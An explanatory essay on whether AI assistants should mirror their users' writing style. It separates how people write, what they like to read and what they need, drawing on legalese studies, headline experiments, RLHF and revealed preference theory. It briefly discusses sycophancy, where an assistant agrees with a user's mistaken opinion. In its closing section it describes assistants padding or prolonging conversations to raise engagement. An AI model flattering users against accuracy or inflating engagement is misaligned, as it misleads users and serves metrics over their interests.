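# Should an AI assistant write like its user? Writing style, reading preference and need

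## How people write, what they like to read, and what they need

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that generates text. Many of them now adapt their answers to the person asking, which developers call personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal of personalization as fitting a model's output to one individual's preferences, in both content and style. One simple way to do this is mirroring, in which the assistant copies some feature of its user, such as answering a casual message casually. Whether mirroring helps depends on how the person writes, what they like to read and what they need, and these don't always match.

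### One question, three answers

Suppose a tenant types this on a phone: "can landlrd keep my depsit if i leave 2 months erly".

An assistant that copies the tenant's style might answer, "prob some of it yeah, depends on ur lease. check what it says abt leaving early". The reply is short and lower-case, like the question, and nothing in it is false.

The tenant might well pick a different answer if offered several: "Quite possibly not all of it. Your lease should have a section on ending early, and that will settle most of this. Plenty of people leave early and still get money back, so try not to worry." This answer has full sentences, correct spelling and some reassurance.

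The answer that best protects the tenant could be less pleasant: "Don't give notice or hand back the keys yet. You might owe rent for the last two months as well, which could come to more than the deposit. Which city are you in, and can you paste the clause about ending the lease early?" The tenant now has to consider a problem they hadn't asked about and find their lease.

Each answer fits a different fact about the tenant. Production style is the length, formality, vocabulary, grammar and tone of a person's writing. Reader preference is which of several texts the person would choose to read. Need is what would leave the person better off by standards they would endorse on reflection, whether or not they like it at the time. The assistant can see production style in the message itself. It can learn a preference if someone asks the tenant or offers a choice. Need depends on facts outside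 the chat, such as the wording of the lease, and may only become clear months later.

The distinction between preference and need predates today's AI assistants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considered several things an AI system might try to follow. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour shows they prefer. Informed preferences are what they would want if they were rational and had the facts. Well-being is what is objectively best for them. Need, as defined above, falls between informed preference and well-being. Gabriel worries that a person could reason well, have full information and still hold any goal, including a self-destructive one. The problem with well-being is that somebody has to decide what is good for the tenant, and the tenant may disagree. Tying need to standards the tenant would endorse leaves that decision to the tenant in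 principle, but nobody can observe those standards directly, so an assistant has to guess at them.

### Two inferences

A designer who wants mirroring to serve users relies on two inferences, from writing to preference and from preference to need. The designer assumes that a person who writes short lower-case messages would like replies in the same style, and that replies the person would like are good for them.

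The inference from writing to preference can fail on its own, and so can the inference from preference to need. The tenant may have typed with one thumb on a bus and much prefer to read proper sentences, which would also serve them better. Another tenant may write tersely and like terse answers, as their writing suggests, but that preference doesn't match what they need. They are quite happy with "prob some of it yeah" and never find out about the two months' rent.

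*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) names four ways preferences can mislead: they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Preferences are adaptive when people want little because they have had little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a tenant who has never got a deposit back might be content with an answer that advises forgetting about it.

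Often both inferences hold. An engineer who types "regex for uk postcode" probably wants one line of code, and that is what helps. In unusual cases, both inferences fail and the errors cancel out. For example, someone might write plainly and enjoy elaborate, flattering answers, but be better served by plain ones. A mirrored reply would help this person, but not for the reasons used to justify mirroring. So showing that mirrored answers helped a group of users would not by itself establish either inference.

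Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, a benchmark for testing how well models adapt their style to users, put the relation between writing and preference into an equation:

p = C a

The vector *a* describes the user's prompts. Each entry is +1 if the prompts show a trait, such as enthusiasm, −1 if they show its opposite, and 0 if the trait plays no part. The vector *p* describes the responses the user wants, with a positive number for each quality they like and a negative number for each they would rather avoid. The matrix *C* converts *a* into *p*. Mirroring of style is a special case in which both vectors list the same traits and *C* is the identity matrix, so enthusiastic prompts call for enthusiastic answers. If *C* were all zeros, a user's prompts would carry no information about their taste. If its diagonal entries were negative, users would want responses that contrast with their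 own style on those traits. The equation has no term for need, and the benchmark scores a response on how well it satisfies *p*, not on how it affects the user afterwards.

### Writing to the user and writing as the user

The assistant writes to the user when it answers whether their landlord can keep the deposit, but it writes as the user when it drafts a letter to the landlord, because the letter goes out under the user's name.

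An assistant drafting a letter has reason to copy the user's style whatever the user likes to read, since people generally want their letters to sound like them. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced email drafts that match the tone and style of messages the user has already sent. Those messages are a better sample than the user's requests to an assistant because the user wrote them for other people to read. Drafts that copied the style of the requests might also copy their typos.

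Researchers and companies do not always distinguish writing on a user's behalf from writing to that user. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes PROSE, a method for drafting emails and summaries on a user's behalf. A model drafts a text, compares it with what the user wrote for the same task, and revises a written description of the user's "preferences" to close the gap. It repeats this until the two texts match, the description stops changing, or it reaches a set number of rounds. It then checks each part of the description against the user's other samples and discards the parts they do not support. Because the method treats the samples as products of the user's preferences, it does not distinguish how the user writes from what the user prefers. This seems reasonable for drafting, but it would be a mistake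 to use the description as a guide to how the same person wants to be answered.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does take something like that step. According to Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*, users can upload samples of their writing, from which Claude generates a matching style for its responses. The company explains that the samples help Claude match the user's "preferred communication approach". This is the inference from writing to preference, built into a menu. (A user could get around it by uploading prose they admire, in which case the sample really would express a preference.)

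OpenAI separates the tasks more carefully in its help page on ChatGPT's "personalities", a set of tones users can choose. The chosen tone applies to how ChatGPT talks to the user. When ChatGPT drafts an email, social media post or résumé, it follows the user's instructions and the context instead, and need not use that tone.

The difference also affects what counts as evidence. Spohn and colleagues point out that some benchmarks score a model on how closely it reproduces a user's own writing. That is a sensible test when the model writes as the user, but ordinary conversation has no such reference text, because users "consume responses and do not author them".

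### Style, dialect, personality and opinion

"Mirroring the user" can mean copying any of four things, and a reason to copy one may not justify copying another.

People vary their writing style from one occasion to the next, including its length, formality, punctuation and use of emoji. A tenant who types "depsit" for "deposit" when writing to an assistant may spell correctly at work.

A dialect is a community's shared variety of a language, with its own grammar. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) studies African American English, whose patterns include double negatives and the omission of forms of "to be", as in "she late". A missing "is" can be a typing slip in one message and correct grammar in another, and an assistant that mirrors "errors" will confuse the two. Unlike sentence length, dialect also carries a history of discrimination and mockery. Sandoval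 and colleagues asked Black Americans separately about systems that reply to them, such as a customer-service bot, and systems that continue their own text, such as email autocomplete. The answer options included automatic adaptation to the user's dialect and a switch the user controls, so respondents could say they wanted the dialect to be available without asking for mirroring.

Personality means lasting traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is. Mirroring it would mean giving an outgoing user an outgoing assistant. OpenAI uses the word differently, defining ChatGPT's "personalities" as the style and tone of its responses, and users can choose one that doesn't resemble them. The line between personality and style is blurry because readers judge personality partly from style, so enthusiastic wording could count as either.

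Unlike the other three, an opinion can be wrong. Suppose the tenant adds, "obviously he owes me the whole thing". Replying in lower case wouldn't mislead the tenant about the law, but agreeing may. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreement that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interest.

### Learning from what people write and from what they pick

An assistant has a writing style before it knows anything about its user, and that style comes largely from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) shows such a model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006, then producing unrelated scraps of web pages.

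*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for turning a language model into an assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the team collected answers they had written to some 13,000 prompts, called demonstrations. Training on these demonstrations then made the model more likely, word by word, to produce similar answers.

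Next came comparisons. The contractors saw between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer *y* a score *r(y)*. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a contractor would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

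Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead means it wins about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to adjust the assistant so that its answers would score higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model trained on demonstrations.

Demonstrations train a model on what people write, and comparisons train it on what people pick. The same contractor could write a plain paragraph and later prefer a longer answer with headings that they would never have written. But demonstrations only loosely match how people usually write, and comparisons only loosely match what they like to read. Someone paid to write demonstrations under instructions is writing carefully for another reader, and probably does not write that way to friends. The comparisons reflected more than taste, because the contractors also had instructions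 to consider truthfulness and harm.

Users' needs affect the rankings only through the contractors' judgment. A contractor who ranks two answers about a lease, for example, never learns what happened to the deposit. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors might understand a request differently from the person who sent it, and could not see the context in which an answer would be used.

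Training methods have changed since 2022. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that models now write most of the demonstrations, because they do it better than most people can at scale, while the leading companies still highly value human comparisons. Developers have also added a stage that rewards answers to tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. A program has no comparable way to check whether the tenant should get a warm answer or a blunt one, and for questions like that Lambert still looks to training on preferences.

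### What personalization adds

Ouyang and colleagues' recipe gives everyone the same default manner, whereas personalization gives the system information about the individual user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists user profiles, past conversations and inferred preferences as the usual sources. Developers can put this information in the prompt, have the system retrieve it from a database when it seems relevant, or train the model further on it.

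Memory is the source users are least likely to notice. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that, depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also draw on custom instructions, where users state what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. OpenAI also describes a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many conversations without being asked.

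Style settings let users state some preferences directly, so the assistant doesn't have to guess them from how they write. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings that let users choose "more", "default" or "less" for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Turning warmth down is not supposed to change how long or complete an answer is.

Memory leaves more room for confusion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember, includes a test prompt for what it labels aggressive personalization. If no stored memory is relevant to the question, the prompt tells the assistant to match its tone and level of detail to the user's "known communication style". That phrase could mean how the user writes or how the user likes to be written to. For a tenant with a long record of hurried, misspelt messages, the two readings could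 produce very different answers. Other memories have nothing to do with style. If the assistant has stored the tenant's city and lease end date, it can skip one of its questions and get sooner to the clause that decides what the tenant owes.

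## Why people write in ways they would not choose to read

The tenant who typed "depsit" was probably in a hurry, and the assistant would understand the word anyway. People often write differently from how they like to read for ordinary reasons like these. The reasons are worth separating because they affect different features of the writing. Haste, for example, affects spelling and length, while professional habits affect vocabulary and sentence structure.

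### Effort for the writer, effort for the reader

The writer of a text does the work of composing it, and the reader does the work of decoding it, so the two can rank the same texts differently. A pair of simple utility functions, which score how well a text suits each of them, makes this clearer:

W = B − E

R = V − D

The writer's score, W, is the benefit B of getting the point across minus the effort E of composing the text. The reader's score, R, is the value V of what they learn minus the effort D of decoding it. Suppose someone could put the same message in hurried or careful prose, with these invented values:

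| | Hurried | Careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to the writer (B) | 9 | 10 |
| Effort of composing (E) | 1 | 6 |
| **Writer's score (W)** | **8** | **4** |
| Value to the reader (V) | 7 | 10 |
| Effort of decoding (D) | 4 | 2 |
| **Reader's score (R)** | **3** | **8** |

Hurried prose scores higher, 8 to 4, when the tenant is writing, but careful prose scores higher, 8 to 3, when the tenant is reading. The result changes because the tenant's share of the work changes, while their tastes stay the same.

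Writers also care about their readers to some degree. If a writer gives the reader's score a weight of *k* and adds it to their own, hurried prose scores 8 + 3*k* and careful prose scores 4 + 8*k*, so the writer takes more care once *k* exceeds 0.8. A tenant asking a landlord to return a deposit has good reason to care how the letter reads, but less reason to care when writing to an assistant that can understand a message with typos.

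The tenant doesn't have to write the assistant's reply, so hurried prose there would save them no effort and would make the reply harder to read.

The model doesn't imply that people generally write worse than they would like to read. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) cites a large body of research on how everyday language reduces effort for both speakers and listeners. For example, people tend to prefer short words and to keep related words close together. Brevity can also suit both sides, as with the engineer's request for one line of code. Problems arise when the text that is easiest to write is hard to read. A lawyer can reuse an old contract clause with almost no effort, for example, but everyone who signs the contract then has to decode it.

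### Lawyers and legalese

In 2023 the same three cognitive scientists, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson, published a study of whether lawyers like the style they write in. They looked particularly at centre-embedding, where a writer interrupts one clause with another. NAPCO's *Why is legalese so bewildering?* gives an example from a venue agreement in which about 20 words separate "insurance" from its verb, "shall be purchased". A reader has to remember the start of the interrupted clause until it resumes.

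The researchers tested how well 105 US attorneys understood and remembered contract extracts, some in legalese and some in plain English with the same meaning. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, the lawyers recalled about 45% of what they read in legalese and more than 50% in plain English. In an earlier study by the same team, laypeople recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain versions. Legal training helped, but laypeople reading plain English remembered about as much as lawyers reading legalese.

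A separate group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain versions of the extracts better in quality and equally enforceable. They thought both they and their clients would be more likely to sign the plain versions, and said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote them.

The researchers considered five explanations for legalese. Lawyers might fail to notice how hard it is to read, use it to impress colleagues, use it to justify their fees, need it to express complex ideas, or simply copy it from older contracts. They concluded that copying fitted the results best. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* adds that templates save lawyers time and money, and that lawyers see them as less risky. This would explain why lawyers keep writing legalese even though many of them would rather read something else.

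Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, criticized the study's design in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, even though he campaigns for clearer contracts. One complaint was that the extract reproduced in the published article was a caricature. It contained the word "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 that contained "negligence". The "simple" version still looked to him like ordinary legalese, so a traditionalist could have rejected the strange version and been comfortable with the simple one.

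This objection matters because, if other extracts were similar, the study may overstate how far lawyers prefer plain English to the contracts they actually see. Adams also points out that the extract lacked stock phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", to which lawyers attach legal consequences and which they might be reluctant to give up. But Adams concedes that including such phrases would have raised doubts about whether the two versions meant the same thing.

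I find Adams less persuasive on enforceability.

Adams argues that two clauses with the same meaning must be equally enforceable, so asking lawyers whether they are is like asking whether the earth is flat or round. But some lawyers think rewording is risky. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, told Scientific American that changing wording already tested in court means "rolling the dice" on how a court will read it. The question therefore measured a belief on which lawyers differ, but their ratings can't establish what a court would do.

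The more important criticism for mirroring is that the study treats lawyers as one group. Adams has met plenty of staunch traditionalists, and lawyers could prefer plain English on average even if a minority write legalese and like it. The researchers also didn't compare each lawyer's own drafting with that lawyer's ratings. The study is good evidence that a profession can produce a style that many of its members would rather not read, but it doesn't show how often individual lawyers write in a style they themselves would rather not read.

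### Writing the way a law is supposed to sound

People who aren't lawyers also write legalese. In a 2024 study, Martínez and colleagues gave 200 American adults, recruited online, eight writing tasks each. In half the tasks, participants played a lawmaker and wrote a law against a crime such as arson or drunk driving. In the other half, they played a fiction writer and wrote a story about someone committing such a crime. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories.

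Stories and laws differ in many ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 80 people. This time they compared writing a law with playing a tour guide who describes a law to foreign visitors. Participants used centre-embedding in 54.6% of sentences when writing laws and 25.7% when describing them.

The researchers call their explanation the magic spell hypothesis. They suggest that people writing laws use unusual sentence structures to signal a law's power to change what people may do, much as people writing spells use rhyme. In a pilot experiment, people rhymed in 58.8% of their sentences when asked to write a spell, compared with 1.8% when they recounted an event involving a spell.

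*Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, from Adams Drafting, offers the simpler explanation that participants had seen turgid legal prose all their lives and imitated it. Adams also argues that laws are a more constrained kind of writing than stories or descriptions. The tour-guide experiment only partly addresses this objection, because an informal description needn't be as exact as a law. The experiments can't separate imitation from a wish to sound authoritative. Either way, the same people wrote very differently depending on their assigned role, so their laws would have been a poor guide to their style in general, let alone to what they like to read.

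The 2024 study also tested whether convoluted sentences build up through editing. In half of the first experiment's tasks, participants drafted a text from a few details and then revised it to include more. They didn't use significantly more centre-embedding in those texts than in the ones they wrote with all the details from the start. This is evidence against the idea that legalese develops through editing, but participants were revising their own drafts, so we can infer little about lawyers who reuse old templates.

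Sounding official doesn't reliably win readers over. *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law* describes an experiment on how people rate legal provisions, in which dense jargon went with greater perceived authority when the sentences were simple and lacked other legal markers such as "shall". In *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, Hansford and Coe (2019) found that complex language could make people less willing to accept the less polarizing of two court decisions.

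Many users write to an assistant the way they write at work. A manager who writes "please advise re: next steps" may be following office habit, and may not want replies in the same style.

### Misjudging the reader

Writers already know what they mean, so they can also produce text that they wouldn't want to read. The tenant knows which city they live in and when the lease ends, so "2 months erly" seems complete to them. They might notice what was missing if a stranger sent them the same message.

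Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. MIT News reports that the 2023 study refuted it as an explanation for legalese, because lawyers who had stopped noticing the difficulty should have recalled both versions equally well. Adams replies that the curse of knowledge is about misjudging an audience. That seems right, because a lawyer can find legalese tiring and still underestimate how much harder it is for a client.

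Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, tested this kind of judgment more directly. They showed professional writers, many of them journalists, six pairs of headlines that *The Washington Post* had already tried out on its readers, and asked them to guess which headline in each pair had attracted more clicks. The writers averaged 3.09 correct out of six, about what chance would produce.

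This was a small part of a study of what readers choose. News sites often test headlines by showing different visitors different versions for the same story. Shulman and colleagues analysed 7,371 such experiments from the *Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories. They scored the headlines for simplicity, using an index that combined common words, readability, a less formal style and character count, then checked whether simpler headlines drew more clicks.

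Readers clicked on simpler headlines more often, but only slightly. The researchers took the simplest and most complex headline in each experiment and correlated the difference in simplicity with the difference in clicks. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squared, these figures mean that simplicity accounted for about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation. Shulman and colleagues point out that small differences add up on a large site. If 70 million monthly visitors each read three stories, raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would add more than 200,000 readers. That matters to a newspaper, but it is little help to an assistant deciding how to answer one person. Clicks also don't measure whether people benefited from reading what they opened.

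Being simple was not the same as being short, either. Character count had no clear relation to clicks at the *Post*, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy. An assistant that gave brief answers to brief messages could still be hard to read.

To find out why simpler headlines did better, the researchers asked 524 people recruited online to choose from a set of ten headlines. Each set mixed control headlines of the same kind with target headlines, which were worded simply for some people and in a complex way for others. About 69% of the people shown simple wording picked a target headline, against about 44% of those shown complex wording. Participants then saw three-word phrases and judged whether each had appeared in the headlines. The researchers measured their sensitivity, with zero meaning that someone couldn't tell old phrases from new ones. The average was 1.23 for simple headlines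 and 0.80 for complex ones, which suggests that people had read the simple ones more closely.

### When practice makes complex prose easier

The result was different for professional writers. Shulman and colleagues gave the same headline-choice and memory tasks to 249 of them, recruited from people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing. Simple wording made no significant difference to what they chose or remembered. They also remembered the phrases better than the general public did.

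This is partial evidence against the idea that how people write differs from what they prefer to read. People who work with words all day may find complex prose easier to decode, which in the effort model would lower D for complex text and narrow the gap between the two versions. If people who write complex prose also tolerate it better as readers, an assistant can learn something about what it can send them from how they write.

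The evidence for this is limited. The researchers didn't measure how complex the participants' own writing was, and journalists may write quite simply. The professionals may also have tried harder, since the task touched on their professional pride and one of the researchers was going to present at the webinar. Most importantly, the professionals showed no clear preference for simple headlines, but they didn't prefer complex ones either.

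Lawyers recalled more legalese than laypeople did, presumably because practice had made it easier for them, but they still rated the plain versions higher. One possible reason is that contracts are longer than headlines. A practised reader can get through a complex headline in seconds, but a contract takes the same effort sentence after sentence.

Not every reader wants simplicity from every text. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites a study in which successful literary works tended to be less readable than unsuccessful ones. *From complexity to clarity*, a review of research on why easy text feels better to read, notes that the usual preference for simplicity may not hold when readers have a practical goal. For example, a tenant with a deposit at stake might willingly work through a difficult clause.

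### A prompt is a request

Even a careful writer with an accurate idea of the reader would usually write a short prompt, because a prompt is a request. It only has to include what the assistant needs to know, so its length doesn't show how much the user needs from the answer. "Plan a week in Lisbon with two kids" is eight words long but calls for a much longer answer. The engineer's "regex for uk postcode" is also short but calls for a single line, a difference that the tasks explain better than the style of either message.

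Public question-and-answer sites show the same imbalance. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. On average, the answers were more than nine times as long as the questions. The researchers removed very short answers, which inflates the ratio somewhat, and they didn't ask the askers how long an answer they wanted. Still, it is normal on these sites to ask for a long answer with a short question.

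Tone may reveal equally little about what a user wants to read. A user who types "fix this" may sound brusque because the request needs no more words, and may welcome a friendly explanation of what went wrong.

### Preferring answers that seem less human

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether readers prefer answers that seem to be written by people like themselves. They showed 100 university students pairs of answers to the same question, one from a user of a question-and-answer site and one from an AI model. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's, and which they would prefer to "like or endorse".

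In 134 pairs, the AI answer came straight from a model with no example to imitate. A majority of students judged the AI answer more human-looking in only 6.7% of these pairs, but a majority preferred it in 60.4%. In more than half the pairs, the majority picked one answer as more human and the other as the one they would endorse.

The researchers then tried making the AI answers more like the human ones. When they gave the model a real answer as an example, its answers looked more human in 25.4% of pairs and students preferred them in 63.4%, both higher than before. The researchers also tried removing passages that over-explained the reasoning and having a model rewrite them. Those answers looked more human in 31.1% of pairs, and students preferred them in 67.4%. The results show that readers can like an answer without thinking that a person wrote it. The margins of error for the preference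 figures overlap, so the rewriting may not have made answers more popular.

This weakens one argument for mirroring, that people want to read the sort of thing people write. But an answer can look human without resembling a particular reader's writing. Zhang and colleagues didn't collect samples of the students' own writing, so they couldn't check whether students who wrote tersely preferred terse answers. The students also answered both questions on the same page, and the researchers acknowledge that one judgment may have influenced the other. For example, a student who had just labelled an answer as human might have judged its flaws more harshly or more leniently.

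The students' choices also differed from the voting on the sites. When the researchers asked AI models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added more explicit reasoning. But among real answers to the same question, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotional appeal and memorable expression were associated with more. Yet the students often preferred the heavily reasoned AI answers when shown them beside human ones.

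The two results needn't conflict. Votes depend partly on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how many people saw it, whereas the students compared two answers side by side with that information hidden. The researchers' collection of human answers also included unpopular ones, which may have been easy to beat. A student choosing between two strangers' answers also didn't ask the question and has no deposit at stake.

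## Why liking a text does not show that it served the reader

A tenant who could lose a deposit might still pick a reassuring answer over one in which the assistant asks to see the lease. Developers who train assistants on choices like this rely on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they prefer.

### What a choice can reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 because he was unhappy with explanations based on "utility", the satisfaction people get from goods. Nobody could observe utility, and saying that people buy things for their utility was close to circular. He wanted to start from what people bought and at what prices. Ten years later, he called the consumer a "guinea-pig" whose market behaviour reveals a pattern of preferences, "if there is such a consistent pattern".

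Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the modern definition. Someone who buys a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p* reveals a preference for it over any other bundle *y* that would have cost no more:

p · x ≥ p · y

Each side is the total cost of a bundle, with each price multiplied by the quantity bought. Suppose coffee costs £3 and cake £2, and someone buys two coffees and one cake for £8. They could have bought one coffee and two cakes for £7, so they have revealed a preference for the extra coffee. The next week the prices swap, and they buy one coffee and two cakes, again for £8, although their earlier order would now cost only £7. This breaks Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who has revealed a preference for *x* over *y* should never reveal one for *y* over *x*.

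Buying coffee shows that someone prefers it to cake only if the café also had cake and the buyer knew that. The buyer's preferences must also be stable, because someone who bought coffee earlier in the week may since have stopped liking it.

### A prompt comes without a menu of answers

When the tenant types "can landlrd keep my depsit", they are choosing how to ask a question. This shouldn't be treated as a choice about reading, because the tenant doesn't yet have any answers to choose between.

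So designers can't use revealed preference theory to infer what kind of answers someone likes from how they write. Writing style might still predict that preference, but designers would have to check whether it does.

A thumbs-up comes closer to a real choice, because the user has at least seen an answer. But they have usually seen only one, so they are choosing a rating rather than an answer. A tenant who gives "prob some of it yeah" a thumbs-up may not know that a better answer was possible. In a pairwise vote, someone picks the better of two answers but may dislike both. ChatGPT's settings for warmth and emoji let users choose between labels, but users have to guess what answers each label will produce.

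### Manners, loyalty and mistaken beliefs

Older theories of choice used preferences to explain what people chose. Revealed preference theory instead starts from the choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. But people choose things for reasons that have little to do with their own taste or benefit.

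Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) makes this point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each confess or stay silent, and each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If both stay silent out of loyalty, an observer who assumes that people choose what is best for themselves will wrongly conclude that silence was individually best for each prisoner.

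Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, added that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, but the choices alone look inconsistent, because a second apple shouldn't make taking one more attractive than taking nothing.

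Norms also affect ratings. A user may click thumbs-up to say thank you. An OpenAI contractor who followed the instructions on truthfulness and harm might have found an answer funny and still ranked it last.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into an unreasonable ban on mentioning mental states. The ban is a problem because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A tenant who votes for the reassuring answer may care a great deal about the money but wrongly believe that the answer is correct. A developer who reads that vote as a taste for reassurance has mistaken a false belief about the law for a preference.

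Game theory makes the problem clear because it requires players to have preferences among outcomes they can't choose directly. Similarly, the tenant can choose an answer, but whether the deposit comes back also depends on the landlord. We can infer from the tenant's vote which outcome they want only if we know what they expect each answer to lead to. With a pairwise vote, we know which two texts the voter compared, but the voter still has to guess at the consequences of each.

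### Where choices and interests come apart

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, take a more moderate view. They say that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has revealed a legitimate preference, and that ice cream parlours should cater to it. But they distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and identify five circumstances that make a gap between the two more likely. Their evidence comes mostly from saving and investment, and the last column below applies it to AI answers.

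| Circumstance | Evidence from saving and investment | Ratings and votes on AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive choice | At four companies, 25–43% of new employees joined a savings plan when they had to opt in, against 86–96% when they had to opt out | Users who keep the default style may never have considered another |
| Complexity | Each ten extra funds on a plan's menu went with 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower participation | A voter who can't follow the legal detail may pick whichever answer is easier to read |
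| Little experience | After workers at Enron and two other firms lost savings held in their employer's shares, workers elsewhere barely reduced their own holdings | Few tenants have disputed many deposits, and they rate the answer before the dispute is over |
| Marketing | Funds tracking the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold | A confident or charming manner can sell a weak answer |
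| Costs now, benefits later | People plan to save and then put it off | Finding the lease is a nuisance today and pays off months later |

Beshears and colleagues illustrate the last row with a simple calculation, which also fits the tenant. Suppose that reading the lease costs 4 points of effort and brings a benefit of 6 points one period later. The tenant gives full weight to anything happening now and half weight to anything later. From a distance, reading the lease looks worthwhile:

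−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

When the time comes, it doesn't:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

A tenant might say on Monday that the assistant's answer on Friday should tell them to read their lease, but on Friday prefer an answer that lets them skip it. Ratings collected right after the answer record only the Friday preference, and the tenant's choices alone can't show which preference reflects their interests.

Collecting more votes wouldn't help. The formula for training reward models assumes that voters' mistakes are random, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, stress that human errors are often systematic. Suppose the blunt answer is worth 2 points to the tenant and the reassuring answer 1, but reassurance adds 2 points of appeal when people vote. The reassuring answer then leads by one point and wins about 73% of the time. A million votes would give a very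 precise estimate of that percentage, but the reassuring answer would still wrongly rank first. The votes wouldn't reveal the error either, because people who truly valued reassurance that much would vote the same way.

### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away. In the model, a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still harm them if it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

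Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees a series of items such as posts or videos. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Until it has had enough, items are worth *v* each on average, and afterwards they are worth nothing. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected number of items, *T*, and the expected net value to the reflective self, *S*, are:

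T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the part where the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. If *S* would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit.

The table shows what happens with some invented values, setting *W* at 1.

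| | p | q | v | Items (T) | Value (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish content | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded content | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of the session. The first also doubles the session's value, while the other two halve that value. A platform that measures only session length would count all three as equal improvements. The last row represents cases where the user needs longer to get what they came for, such as when they watch a long series of instructional videos but one short video would have been enough.

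If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, the user stays longer and gets less out of it. At *p* = 0.9 the session lasts 14 items and is worth 1 point. Just above 0.91 the session's value turns negative and the user quits altogether. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero, with no earlier decline to warn the platform.

An assistant could lengthen conversations in either of the harmful ways, by ending every answer with a tempting offer to say more or by spreading the tenant's advice over six messages. But a conversation differs from a feed because the user has to type something to continue, which gives them a chance to reflect and stop. Each answer also depends on the question before it, whereas items in the model are independent. The calculation shows how engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do in conversations with an assistant.

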